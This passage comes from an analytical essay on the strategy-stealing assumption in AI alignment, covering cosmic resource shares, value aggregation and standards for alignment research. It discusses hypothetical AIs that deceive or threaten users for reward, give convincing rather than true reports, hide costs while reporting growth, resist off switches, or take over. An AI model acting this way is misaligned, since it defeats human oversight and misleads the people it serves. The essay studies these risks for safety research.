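People can also limit their own spending by putting nine tenths of their wealth into trusts that reinvest everything and living off the remaining tenth. They would then lose share once rather than gradually. At a 20% return, the remaining tenth covers the fixed spending in the example above. Trammell and Patel expect such arrangements to become more common, partly because it may be easier to bind an AI to a policy than a person. An aligned AI would also make a better trustee than the staff of Christiano's foundation, whose own values gradually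 influence its decisions.

But the trust has to end at some point, because wealth that nobody may ever spend is useless to the people it is for. Its founders could set an end date, or let their descendants open it once those descendants met an agreed standard of deliberation. Every earlier generation would have a reason to break the trust open, and a government short of money might do so.

An agreement with the AI could protect people's share more directly. The two sides might agree now that humans will own 99% of distant galaxies, however much capital each side has on Earth by the time anyone arrives. People could then spend freely without giving up their share of the far future. The AI might accept because a guaranteed 1% could be better than the heavy taxes or prohibition that a large majority could impose.

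The majority can't wait long to make this offer. At 2% a year, humans still have 93% of all wealth after a century, but only half after 230 years. By then the AI has little reason to grant them anything. The agreement also has to hold after the balance shifts, so it needs a means of enforcement that the AI can't buy.

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could sign such an agreement, because it cares only about how many it ends up with. Some other values would leave much less room for a deal.

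### Values that never stop investing

A paperclip maximiser eventually has to stop investing and make paperclips, but an AI with locust-like values never has to stop, because it values expansion itself. In Carlsmith's galaxy race, the locusts burn all of each galaxy they reach to travel 1% faster to the next one.

Carlsmith adds that such agents needn't be mindless, since they have to build spaceships and outwit their rivals. Someone in his audience suggested that a clever AI might release a simple blight in each galaxy. He replied that a blight would work less well against intelligent opponents and unfamiliar problems.

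Robin Hanson modelled a wasteful race of this kind in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, the colonists at the frontier are always descendants of those who moved on fastest. After enough steps, selection leaves only colonists who use what they find to launch more ships, whatever their ancestors wanted. Carlsmith thinks ordinary colonists could in principle agree to slow such a race, but locusts would refuse.

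Carl Shulman has argued that pursuing good ends slows expansion very little. Colonists can use a small part of each place they reach to build the next ships and keep the rest for later. Stars last for billions of years, so colonists who plan to create happy lives can wait to do so until the frontier has passed. On this view, they expand almost as fast as the locusts and still have nearly everything left. Shulman's argument and Carlsmith's example differ in how much a ship gains from burning a whole galaxy instead of a little of it.

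### The physics that decides the race

Nothing can travel faster than light, so extra energy adds less and less speed. The table shows a ship's kinetic energy at each speed, relative to a ship of the same mass at half the speed of light, and its travel time to a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, about as far as Andromeda.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Energy | Journey in years |
|---|---|---|
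| 50% | 1 | 5,000,000 |
| 90% | 8.4 | 2,778,000 |
| 99% | 39 | 2,525,000 |
| 99.9% | 138 | 2,503,000 |

Going from 50% to 90% of light speed nearly halves the travel time. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes three and a half times the energy and shortens the trip by less than 1%. If careful colonists can already reach 99%, locusts gain very little by using more energy. But if engineering limits keep everyone near 50%, for example because ships can't survive collisions with dust at higher speeds or can't slow down on arrival, a breakthrough that consumed vast resources might give a large advantage.

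Burning a galaxy also takes time. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so gathering energy from all of it at the centre takes at least 50,000 years. Increasing a ship's speed by 1%, from 90% to 90.9% of light speed, shortens the trip to Andromeda by only 27,500 years. Locusts who waited for the whole galaxy's energy would therefore arrive later than if they had left with the energy nearby. On a journey of a billion light years, the same increase saves 11 million years, so burning a galaxy first could be worth the delay.

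Even a small advantage in speed matters if whoever reaches a galaxy first can hold it against latecomers. At those two speeds, the slower side with a fifty-year head start would arrive first only within about 4,500 light years, a small part of the Milky Way, and the faster side would get everything beyond that.

How much people lose by keeping up then depends on how often they have to burn a galaxy. If they can launch ships to every destination from one galaxy, they could burn that one and keep all the others. If every ship has to refuel by burning each galaxy it stops in, people who match the locusts keep their share of the territory but have nothing left in it to use. If they had to burn only 1% of each galaxy, they would lose 1% of the future, which most people would gladly accept.

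Nobody knows enough about the engineering to say which of these cases is right. But all the parties start in the same solar system, where a majority can still inspect launch sites and forbid departures. Once a ship has left at 99.9% of the speed of light, a pursuer that leaves a year later at 99.99% needs more than a thousand years to catch it.

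## Whether keeping the same share is a good enough goal

A share of influence can be worth little even if nobody destroys any galaxies. In the comments on Christiano's 2019 post, Dai noticed that people, including Dai, had been using "strategy-stealing assumption" for two different claims. The narrow claim is that humans can gain as much flexible influence as an unaligned AI. The broad claim adds that this would lead to an acceptable future. Christiano had wanted to use the assumption to argue that a particular kind of AI would turn out well, which requires the broad claim.

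### What 99% of influence is worth

Suppose value simply adds up, so that two equally good galaxies are worth twice as much as one. Let h be the human share of resources. Let u be the value people get from each unit of resources and w the value that comes from each unit the AI controls, both measured against the best possible use. As a fraction of the best possible future, the total is

V = h × u + (1 − h) × w

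If value is proportional to resources, people with 99% of influence who use it perfectly get 99% of what matters, assuming the AI produces nothing of value with the rest. Scale matters enormously on this view. In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), written partly with Fin Moorhouse, William MacAskill counts 20 billion galaxies within reach. A wonderful civilisation that never left the Milky Way would therefore achieve one part in 20 billion of what it could have.

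Many people would be content with far less. Suppose a single galaxy gives half of all possible value, and G galaxies give G/(G + 1). One per cent of the reachable universe is 200 million galaxies, so people with 1% would have nearly everything they could want. They should then care more about being certain of a small share than about getting a larger one. Christiano's 99% is an average, so it could mean a 99% chance of everything and a 1% chance of nothing. On this view, a guaranteed 1% is better than that gamble.

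It is also possible that only a rare, well-chosen use of resources has much value. Suppose the best use is a thousand times as good as any other, and people put 1% of their resources into it. Then u is about 0.011, and people with 99% of influence get about 1.1% of the possible value. People with half the influence who put 2% into the best use would do about as well.

| View | Value with 99% of influence | With 50% | With 1% |
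|---|---|---|---|
| Value grows in line with resources | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| One galaxy gives half of all possible value | Over 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |
| Only the best use is worth much | 1.1% | 0.55% | 0.01% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse think something like the last row is likely, because the best examples of most things are far better than typical ones. In one small survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about what future minds could experience, but the range of possible minds is much wider than the range of human ones.

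They also doubt that many views are as easily satisfied as the middle row suggests. If a view caps the total value of the universe, including any distant aliens, humans can change that total only slightly, and value is practically linear over such a small range. If it caps good and bad things separately, a tiny amount of misery can cancel much of the good. For example, if one happy solar system gets more than halfway to the cap on good things, one miserable solar system gets more than halfway to an equal cap on bad ones. A single miserable system among the 10²² stars within reach would then cancel more than half of all possible value.

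This makes the AI's 1% more important than it looks. If the AI fills its part with suffering that counts a hundred times as heavily as happiness, then w is −100 and V is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. That is worse than an empty universe, even though humans would have kept their full share.

In the essays, a future that scores 1.1% is worse than a gamble with a 2% chance of the best future and a 98% chance of extinction. Many people will find that hard to accept about a future full of happy people. MacAskill and Moorhouse also find it hard to accept, and point out that someone can think a gamble has the higher expected value and still think it wrong to take.

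### Christiano's reasons for optimism

How large u is depends on what people want in the long run. Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* predicts that patient people will gain influence, and gives several reasons to trust their wishes for the distant future. People seem to judge the far future by more public-spirited standards than they apply to their own affairs, even when nobody will hold them to account. Most want to follow the values they would have after careful thought, and dislike attempts to lock in values hastily. Even someone who cares only about their own nation wants its people to flourish, which is similar to wanting people in general to flourish. Hardly anybody wants a large fraction of civilisation's resources for themselves.

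Christiano expected that if people bargain successfully, the mixture of their long-term values would be worse than his own, in his judgment, by "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000". A factor of 10 makes u equal to 0.1, so 99% of influence gives 9.9% of the value he could hope for. Raising the share by one percentage point would add only 0.1 percentage points of value, while using resources 10% better would add about one point.

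Christiano also thought that explicit altruists would create most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of resources. Self-interested people have little reason to create new happy lives, or to check whether the machines that fill their economy experience anything. He admitted that his impressions came mostly from academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

### Crawford's reply

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, disputes every premise of this argument, starting with the claim that those who care most about the future will have the most influence over it. These people may be slow to act because they know that the stakes are high and that they are unsure of both the facts and their own values. People with short-term aims can also change the distant future without meaning to. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States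 from the Paris climate agreement.

Nor do people who care about the distant future necessarily share Christiano's values, since Nazis, Maoists and religious extremists have had long-term plans too. Crawford models this with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory,

dx/dt = x × (f − f̄)

where x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which it spreads and f̄ is the average rate. In one run, people with roughly Christiano's values start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5. A fanatical group starts at 0.2% and spreads at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The first group grows to just over 20% and then shrinks. By that point the fanatics already make up half the population.

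Even if well-meaning people had all the influence, they could fail to give their AI the values they intended, or give it values they later regretted. Crawford concludes that we should be deeply uncertain whether the future will be good, but does not claim that it will be bad.

The reply about fanatics is the strongest, because Christiano's evidence about people's values hardly covers them. But Crawford concedes that no single fanatical group is likely to spread faster than everyone else forever. The fanatics' faster growth is also an assumption of the model. If strategy stealing worked between human groups, the others could copy whatever made the fanatics successful, and the fanatics would stay at 0.2%. Crawford's worry is therefore most serious where others can't or won't copy them, for example because a simple creed wins converts more easily or because the fanatics are willing to kill their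 opponents.

### A narrow target

MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives and keeps control, the future will be 5% to 10% as good as the best one it could realistically achieve. His earlier estimate was below 1%. The new estimate is close to Christiano's factor of ten, although the two men measure against different ideals.

The estimate is low partly because one mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent future. People might settle the universe but create far too few lives, or lives that are blissful but empty. They might own digital minds that deserve better treatment, or let whoever reaches other star systems first claim them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest multiplying the scores for such issues instead of averaging them. With five independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average score is 1/2 but the average product is 1/32, or about 3%.

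Humanity's share of influence could be one of the five scores. If it is 0.99 and the other four are 0.5, the future is worth about 6% of the maximum. Winning the last percentage point of influence would hardly change this, while raising one of the other scores from 0.5 to 0.6 would bring it to 7.4%. One reader objected that the scores can't be negative, so the model leaves out futures worse than nothing.

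People might still hit a narrow target if they aimed at it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider several reasons to expect this and find each of them weak:

- People already agree on a lot. But they agree mainly on things that are useful for many purposes, such as health and wealth. Someone who wants pure bliss and someone who wants achievement both favour curing diseases now, and would design very different worlds once nobody was ill.
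- Superintelligent advisers could settle moral questions. But people may not want to act on the answers. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that years of ethical reflection would lead them to spend the money differently, and buy the present anyway.
- Very rich people run out of selfish things to buy. But billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return, and some selfish wishes, such as owning more galaxies than a rival, have no limit.

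MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in trade. If most people would be satisfied with a pleasant life in the Milky Way, a small minority who want to create as many happy lives as possible could offer them that in exchange for the other galaxies. Both sides would get nearly everything they want, so a group with a small share of influence could achieve a large share of the value it cares about. The same bargain might work with an AI that wants paperclips, if humans are the easily satisfied side. It doesn't work well when both parties want every galaxy for incompatible uses. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in 100 is altruistic, altruists will make up about one in ten of the people who always want more resources, which would give them a reasonable bargaining position.

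Threats could undo these gains. If people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and harms count as much as benefits, the future loses 2% of its potential value. If harms count a hundred times as much, the harm outweighs all the good done with the other 99%.

### Responses to the essays

One reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepted the *Better Futures* essays' claim that the best futures are a narrow target, but doubted that people should steer towards them. The essays compare reaching such a future to finding a small island. The reader would rather improve the ship, so that society keeps moving into better waters, because by the essays' own estimates the voyage will probably miss the island.

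MacAskill's practical aim is close to this, and flexible influence suits it well. He wants what he calls viatopia, a society where the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions thoughtfully.

Moorhouse added that a future with a low score, even a hundred-thousandth of what is possible, could still have far more joy and freedom than people have ever known. This is a good reason not to despise a future in which humans merely keep their share, though on a linear view the loss is just as large.

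### An AI that respects its user's mistakes

Dai worries that people who have both influence and an obedient AI may waste both. Suppose someone's AI preserves their 99% share of influence, and they then irreversibly commit half of it to a cause they would have rejected after more thought. They have 49.5% left for everything else, even though no rival took anything from them. An AI that deferred to them would have helped them do this.

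An AI that followed the preferences they would have on reflection could prevent the waste only by overriding their actual decision. Dale and Saad raise a more basic doubt in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Some people are sadists, so it is far from obvious that AI should serve human preferences.

A participant in the discussion of *Better Futures* suggested using a pause in AI development to make AI better at moral philosophy, so that it could be a competent and critical adviser instead of doing whatever people seem to want. Such an adviser could warn users before they commit and still leave the choice to them. It would be less helpful to users who never ask for advice or whom a rival has already manipulated.

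### Values that change between generations

Even people who use their influence well will hand it on to others who want different things. A sixteenth-century noble might have wanted the world to keep its hereditary ranks and its one true faith. Humans have become far more powerful since then, but they use hardly any of that power for what he wanted. If each generation keeps 90% of what its parents cared about, only 12% is left after 20 generations, or about 500 years.

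An AI could avoid this by building successors with exactly its own values. The noble could not copy that strategy because he could only raise and educate children, and Christiano has described human descendants as "very lossy copies". Strategy stealing failed completely from the noble's point of view, although humanity as a whole lost nothing.

Christiano minds this kind of drift less than drift towards an AI's values, and his 2013 post suggests why he trusts later generations more. He is most attached to the values he has because he is human, less attached to those that come from his childhood, and least attached to those that depend on his blood sugar. His descendants will be human too, so they are likely to keep the values he cares about most. He also feels he owes some support to his peers' values.

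MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people today approve of how values have changed partly because those changes shaped their own values. They also note that much moral progress came from mistreated groups who protested and organised. Chickens can't protest or organise, though humans kill some 200 million of them a day, and people could design digital minds that never complain. Trust in later generations is therefore easiest to justify when those they might wrong can object.

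### Whether today's division is the right starting point

Keeping the same share also takes today's division as the standard, and people could reasonably aim for something else.

A large majority might aim for more than keeping its share. If humans who hold a 99% share can stop an unaligned AI from using its 1%, they end up with everything. On the linear view they gain one percentage point, which may not be worth a war. If the AI would fill its part with suffering, as in the example above, they turn a future worse than nothing into a very good one. But 51% of people could use the same reasoning to dispossess the other 49%. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a majority would ban things that a minority values highly but the majority cares little about, as most rich countries have done with psychedelic drugs. A majority therefore needs some reason for stopping a rival other than having the power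 to do it.

People might also be better off accepting a smaller share. Half of a total of 1,000 is worth more than 99% of a total of 100, so they could gladly let AI own much of an economy that it makes far richer. But economic growth doesn't increase the supply of some resources, such as galaxies, and a smaller share of those is better only if it comes with something else, such as safety. If humans could keep 99% with a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, or 80% with a 90% chance, they could expect 59% of the total in the first case and 72% in the second. A generous settlement with AI could therefore be worthwhile if it made catastrophe sufficiently less likely.

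Keeping each person's share the same would preserve today's inequality on a cosmic scale. According to figures MacAskill and Moorhouse use, billionaires own about 4% of the world's wealth. If people divided 20 billion galaxies in proportion to wealth, some 3,000 billionaires would get about 270,000 each. An equal division would give everyone alive two and a half. Much of today's wealth also comes from conquest, slavery or luck, none of which entitles anyone to a share of the galaxies.

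The best argument for starting from today's division is that people already know what it is. Trying to replace it could set off a struggle for power, and people can redistribute flexible influence later, once they have thought about what is fair. But the winners may have less reason to share by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the timing of a bargain can change its result. People who are not yet rich may be satisfied with comfort and security, but once they have those, they may want as many galaxies as they can get. People also don't yet know what they will want after long reflection, which makes it easier to agree on fair rules now. If influence were divided equally instead, some people would waste their share or use it to do harm.

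Some AIs may have claims of their own. If digital minds can suffer, enjoy life and make plans, a world that reserves 99% of everything for humans could resemble an aristocracy. If there were a thousand such minds for every human, and they split the remaining 1% equally, each human would have 99,000 times as much as each of them. Moorhouse mentions people who hope for worthy successors to humanity and would not regard a transfer of influence to such minds as a loss. They think w in the formula could be as high as u, or higher. Similarly, MacAskill argues that an AI that displaced humans would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who calls an AI takeover bad for the long run must judge that civilisation to be worse than a human one.

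Digital minds can copy themselves. If each copy had a vote, whoever made the most copies would soon control the government, and anything distinctive in human values could disappear. People could give AIs some of what they may be owed by protecting them from suffering and letting them own property, without dividing all influence by headcount. Whether that would be just depends on which AIs have experiences that matter morally and what they would want for themselves.

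## Applying the assumption as a standard for alignment research

People need to keep some influence to be able to share it fairly with one another or with digital minds. Christiano used the strategy-stealing assumption to work out what standard their AI must meet for them to keep it. An AI that made the future good by itself would have to know what is good. If the assumption holds, researchers can aim for a lower standard, an AI that lets people compete without giving up control and decide later what they want. Christiano calls these "lowered goalposts" an important part of why he thinks people can solve alignment.

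### A lower bar

Taylor's *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* explains the approach by dividing any plan into an expansion strategy, which gains influence, and a payload, which is what the influence is eventually used for. A well-meaning party can use a rival's expansion strategy and keep its own payload. Researchers therefore take a design for an AI that would do something bad and look for an equally powerful one that wouldn't. Taylor called this summary a caricature, but Christiano mostly accepted it.

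In the discussion that followed, Christiano said that an aligned AI has to be competent and help people stay in control of it while they reflect in whatever way they prefer, but it doesn't need to share the values they would reach. Dai replied that failing to work out someone's considered values looks like a kind of incompetence, and an AI that fails at this may fail at other things too. Christiano answered that he would happily use a toaster designed by a less capable engineer without any theory of how the engineer thinks. Dai thought a toaster was harmless because it has no influence on its owner's reasoning, whereas a microprocessor can contain flaws and back doors that are very hard to find. An AI that manages someone's affairs is more like the microprocessor, so its users need better evidence than a few good results.

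Taylor also doubted that people can keep the payload separate, since power can corrupt them while they are gathering it.

*Scalable AI control* adds that a method should keep working as AI improves. Christiano tests this by imagining a system that always chooses whatever output will earn the most reward. The party planner with the reward button would have a reason to deceive or threaten its user, so that method works only while AI is too weak to do this. He didn't predict that AI would develop this way, and guessed that developers would learn to make AI do what they want by the time they could make it do much at all. But researchers learn nothing by assuming this, just as someone designing safety features for future cars learns nothing by assuming that those cars will be safe anyway.

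### What training cannot check

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) described an obstacle that might defeat every method Christiano knew. Suppose strategy A would fill the world with paperclips, and strategy A* would gain just as much influence for people. The existence of A* doesn't help people unless they can tell that A* is good for them.

Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. Alice's next words are accessible, but her thoughts are not, even if a model represents them to predict what she will say. If trainers reward the model for plausible and consistent answers about Alice's thoughts, it might learn to report what it has worked out. But it might instead learn to give the answers they find most convincing, which would earn at least as much reward.

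Christiano compares people who rely on accessible information to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure, so its software would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience and its research would stop. An AI that used everything it knew would outcompete the company. People are at a disadvantage because they need one particular thing to be accessible (how well their plans are really going), while an AI becomes dangerous if any ambitious goal is accessible.

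This also changes how to classify Dai's worry about resources whose value a user doesn't recognise. Christiano replied that it would be a failure of alignment research if unaligned AIs knew a resource was valuable and aligned AIs either didn't know or couldn't connect it to what their users want.

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, published a report that illustrated the problem with a story about a vault. An AI guards a diamond while the owner watches through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may have predicted this, but the owner sees nothing wrong. The center asked how to train a "reporter" that reads the AI's internal state and truthfully says whether the diamond is still there. An honest reporter gives the same answers as one that merely predicts what a person watching the screen would believe, except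 when the camera is misleading, and in those cases people can't supply the right answer for training. The center considered many training methods and found a possible way for each to fail.

Researchers have since made progress on easier versions of this problem. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could still tell true statements from false ones, recovering 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings. A model can therefore represent a correct answer that it doesn't give. But the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could check that the classifier worked. Developers can also monitor a model's chain of thought, as long as it stays readable.

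*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic staff, judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned. However, a model's behaviour on work that people can check is weak evidence of how it will behave on work that they can't.

### Equal skill at every aim

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, uses "strategy-stealing" to describe a single AI that is equally good at pursuing all the different things people might want. This property matters even without a rival. Suppose two groups of people start with equal resources and use the same AI. One group wants profit, and the AI increases its resources by 10% a year. The other wants a thriving town, and the AI manages only 8%. After fifty years, the first group has 71% of their combined resources. Humans as a whole have lost nothing, but a larger share of their resources now serves values that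 are easy to state.

To test for this property, someone could do the following:

1. Give copies of an AI the same money and the same market, but different users. One user wants the largest possible bank balance, another wants contented neighbours and a third wants new scientific knowledge.
2. Let the copies gather resources for a fixed time. All three users need money, so the copies should do about equally well.
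3. Let each copy spend what it has on its user's aim. Ask judges who have more time and information than the AI's trainers to assess the results.
4. Compare each result with the best that specialists have achieved for the same aim on the same budget. This corrects for the fact that contented neighbours are harder to produce than a bank balance.

An AI fails the test if it reaches 90% of the specialists' standard for the bank balance but only 60% for the neighbours. It might have learned to replace a vague aim with a measurable proxy, such as answers to a satisfaction survey. It might also have learned to persuade people instead of doing the task. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* suggests that, by default, AI may be much better at convincing people it did what they wanted than at doing it.

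An AI could pass the test and still be uncompetitive, because it could be equally slow at everything. An AI can also gather flexible influence as well as any rival but fail when it has to use that influence.

Hubinger expects early advanced AI to try to do what people want without fully working out what that is, so he considers this kind of neutrality very important. He also hopes that separating how an AI pursues goals from which goals it has would make alignment easier to verify. A critic doubted that anyone could separate the two cleanly, or that neutrality means much apart from a particular environment. The comparison with specialists answers part of this objection, since they face the same environment. The critic also asked why people couldn't tell the AI to hold back on the aims it understands until it understands the rest. People could do this, but they would lose ground to any rival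 that didn't wait.

### Judging a research proposal

The lower bar gives researchers a way to examine a proposed alignment method before anyone builds a powerful AI with it:

1. Name the unaligned benchmark. Choose a specific design that developers might otherwise use, and assume it gets very good at whatever its training rewards.
2. List the strategies for gaining influence that the benchmark would have.
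3. For each strategy, ask whether the aligned AI could find an equivalent. This includes recognising that the equivalent is good for its user.
4. Ask whether the aligned AI could carry it out, given what its users and their laws allow.
5. Record whether each failure needs a technical or a political remedy.
6. Repeat the exercise for a more capable benchmark. A method that passes only against today's AI will need more work later, and nobody knows how much.

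*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares the two kinds of remedy to those for climate change. A political remedy stops people from emitting greenhouse gases, and a technical one makes it cheap to avoid emitting them. If aligned AI is about as profitable as unaligned AI, most people will choose it, and the few who don't can't outgrow everybody else. Technical work can't solve the problem when a strategy has no acceptable equivalent, so those strategies require rules and enforcement.

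### An example: training on human approval

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning what a user wants from their feedback. In a typical version, people rate an AI's results, a separate model learns to predict their ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the AI to produce results with high predicted ratings. The benchmark for this method is an equally capable AI that has come to pursue its own long-term goal and uses everything it knows.

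| Strategy the benchmark gains | Could the approved AI find an equivalent? | Could it carry it out? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a business with steady monthly profits | Yes | Yes, because people can see the money | None needed |
| Develop a technology that takes thirty years to pay off | Perhaps | Only if people approve of it long before it pays | Technical: learn what the AI expects to happen |
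| Protect a reputation that no accounts record | Perhaps | Not if neglecting it makes results look better | Technical: reveal hidden costs |
| Merge with other AIs | Yes | Not if its users insist on an off switch | Political: forbid such mergers |
| Threaten to destroy what others want | Yes | No, because its users have too much to lose | Political: prevention and deterrence |

The method does well when people soon see the full results, but worse when some of them stay hidden. For example, an approved AI might report 12% growth every year while using up goodwill worth 8% of the company, so the company really grows by 4%. A rival that maintains its goodwill grows by 8%. The approved AI's reports look better than the rival's every year, but its users still lose a 99-to-1 lead in about 120 years.

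Waiting longer before rating the results would reveal some of these harms but slow training, and thirty years is too long to wait. Other AIs could help people predict the results, but people would then need to know whether those AIs were reporting honestly. The proposal therefore depends on progress with the vault problem, at least for slow strategies.

The table assumes that the AI really wants to serve its users. Training on approval might instead produce an AI like Christiano's employee who cares only about performance reviews, and that AI would fail regardless of the table's comparisons.

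### Whether to make it the goal

In the comments on Christiano's post, Dai argued that the word "assumption" hides a choice of goal, because researchers are choosing to work on making it true that people can match an unaligned AI's strategies. Dai thought this goal was sensible only if researchers could achieve it without too much difficulty and if people would then get most of what they really want. Otherwise, Dai thought it would make more sense to seek a lead large enough to prevent anyone from building unaligned AI, or to persuade the world's governments to prevent it together. Dai suggested calling strategy stealing a goal or a framework instead.

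Christiano replied that he had meant the assumption as a premise for arguing that, if it held, a particular AI would turn out well. He agreed that the research goal could use a better name.

Some readers accept nearly all of the eleven ways Christiano says the assumption could fail, but reject his conclusion. The post persuaded one reviewer that the assumption is mostly false, because these failures would let unaligned AI gain more than its share even in nearly ideal conditions, and the reviewer thought the events of 2020 had left little hope of such conditions. Another reader would have ended the post by telling people to stop wasting time on the idea. Hubinger, by contrast, nominated the post for an award because the ways the assumption fails show which problems people need to solve.

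Whether the approximation is good enough depends on the size and duration of each failure, not just the number of failures. If each of the eleven took away 1% of what humans had left, a 99% share would fall to 89%. If each took away 5%, it would fall to 56%. A single failure that permanently slowed human growth would eventually do more damage than either. The standard is therefore more useful to people who estimate the size and duration of each failure than to those who quote it as a general reassurance.

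A game from a later forum discussion shows that failures can remain even if both sides have equally good AI. In the game, only one of two parties can win. The cautious party values its own victory at 3, its rival's at 2 and the ruin of both at 0. The rival values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. Each in turn can surrender, pass or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of ruining both. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

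The rival will press the button on its turn, because pressing is worth 1.8 to it and passing only 1.5. The cautious party moves first and can foresee this, so it surrenders, which is worth 2 to it, compared with 1.8 for pressing and 1.2 for passing. The rival wins everything without taking any risk, only because the cautious party cares more about avoiding ruin.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that once people have almost solved alignment, the contest is mostly zero-sum for those who care about long-run resources, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. Another participant said that people who mention strategy stealing usually want to know why it fails in a given situation and how much that matters.

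### What to work on

Researchers who adopt Christiano's goal should work on methods that add little overhead and keep working as AI improves, and on finding out what a model has learned. They should give less priority to methods that make one cautious company's AI safe but much slower. Christiano has also suggested that there is probably, for any AI design, either a way to align it with little overhead or an argument for why nobody can. Such an argument could help persuade governments to restrict the design. A critic replied that the people who most need persuading would expect some other design to work.

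Carlsmith sets a different standard. He defines solving the alignment problem as building superintelligent agents, being able to use their main abilities safely, and avoiding losing control to rogue AI. Like Christiano, he doesn't require the AI to share all of people's values. But he also doesn't require it to keep up with reckless developers indefinitely, so a company could solve the problem by his definition and still have too little power to stop a rogue AI elsewhere.

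He accepts this because he mainly wants safe help with what comes next, such as designing the next generation of AI and improving cooperation between governments. His standard favours work on getting trustworthy help from AI that is only somewhat more capable than people, including by restricting what it can do. That AI could then help make later systems competitive. How well this works depends on how much time people have. A 99-to-1 lead can last for centuries or disappear in about a decade, depending on how much faster AI grows.

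Someone who thinks competitive alignment is out of reach has more reason to help a trusted developer gain and keep a decisive lead, protect its models from theft and prepare defences. A reviewer of *Inaccessible Information* expects an unavoidable trade-off between safety and performance, and hopes for a period when aligned superhuman AI exists without unaligned AI of similar power, so that people can use the aligned AI to build a defence system. This plan gives enormous power to whoever has the lead. One participant in the review of Christiano's 2019 post suggested that some people fear such concentrated power and so bet on open competition, hoping that defence will have the advantage.

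For prevention, governments need inspectors, ways to track large computing projects and agreements that countries can verify. They may also need force. Christiano replied to Taylor that a weak party that stands to gain from open competition will refuse to join an agreement unless the others offer it very generous terms. He considered it reasonably likely that strong parties would then use force, and described alignment as a first line of defence or a complement to regulation. Good coordination can make up for technical weakness, so researchers who fall slightly short of the standard can still make governments' job much easier.
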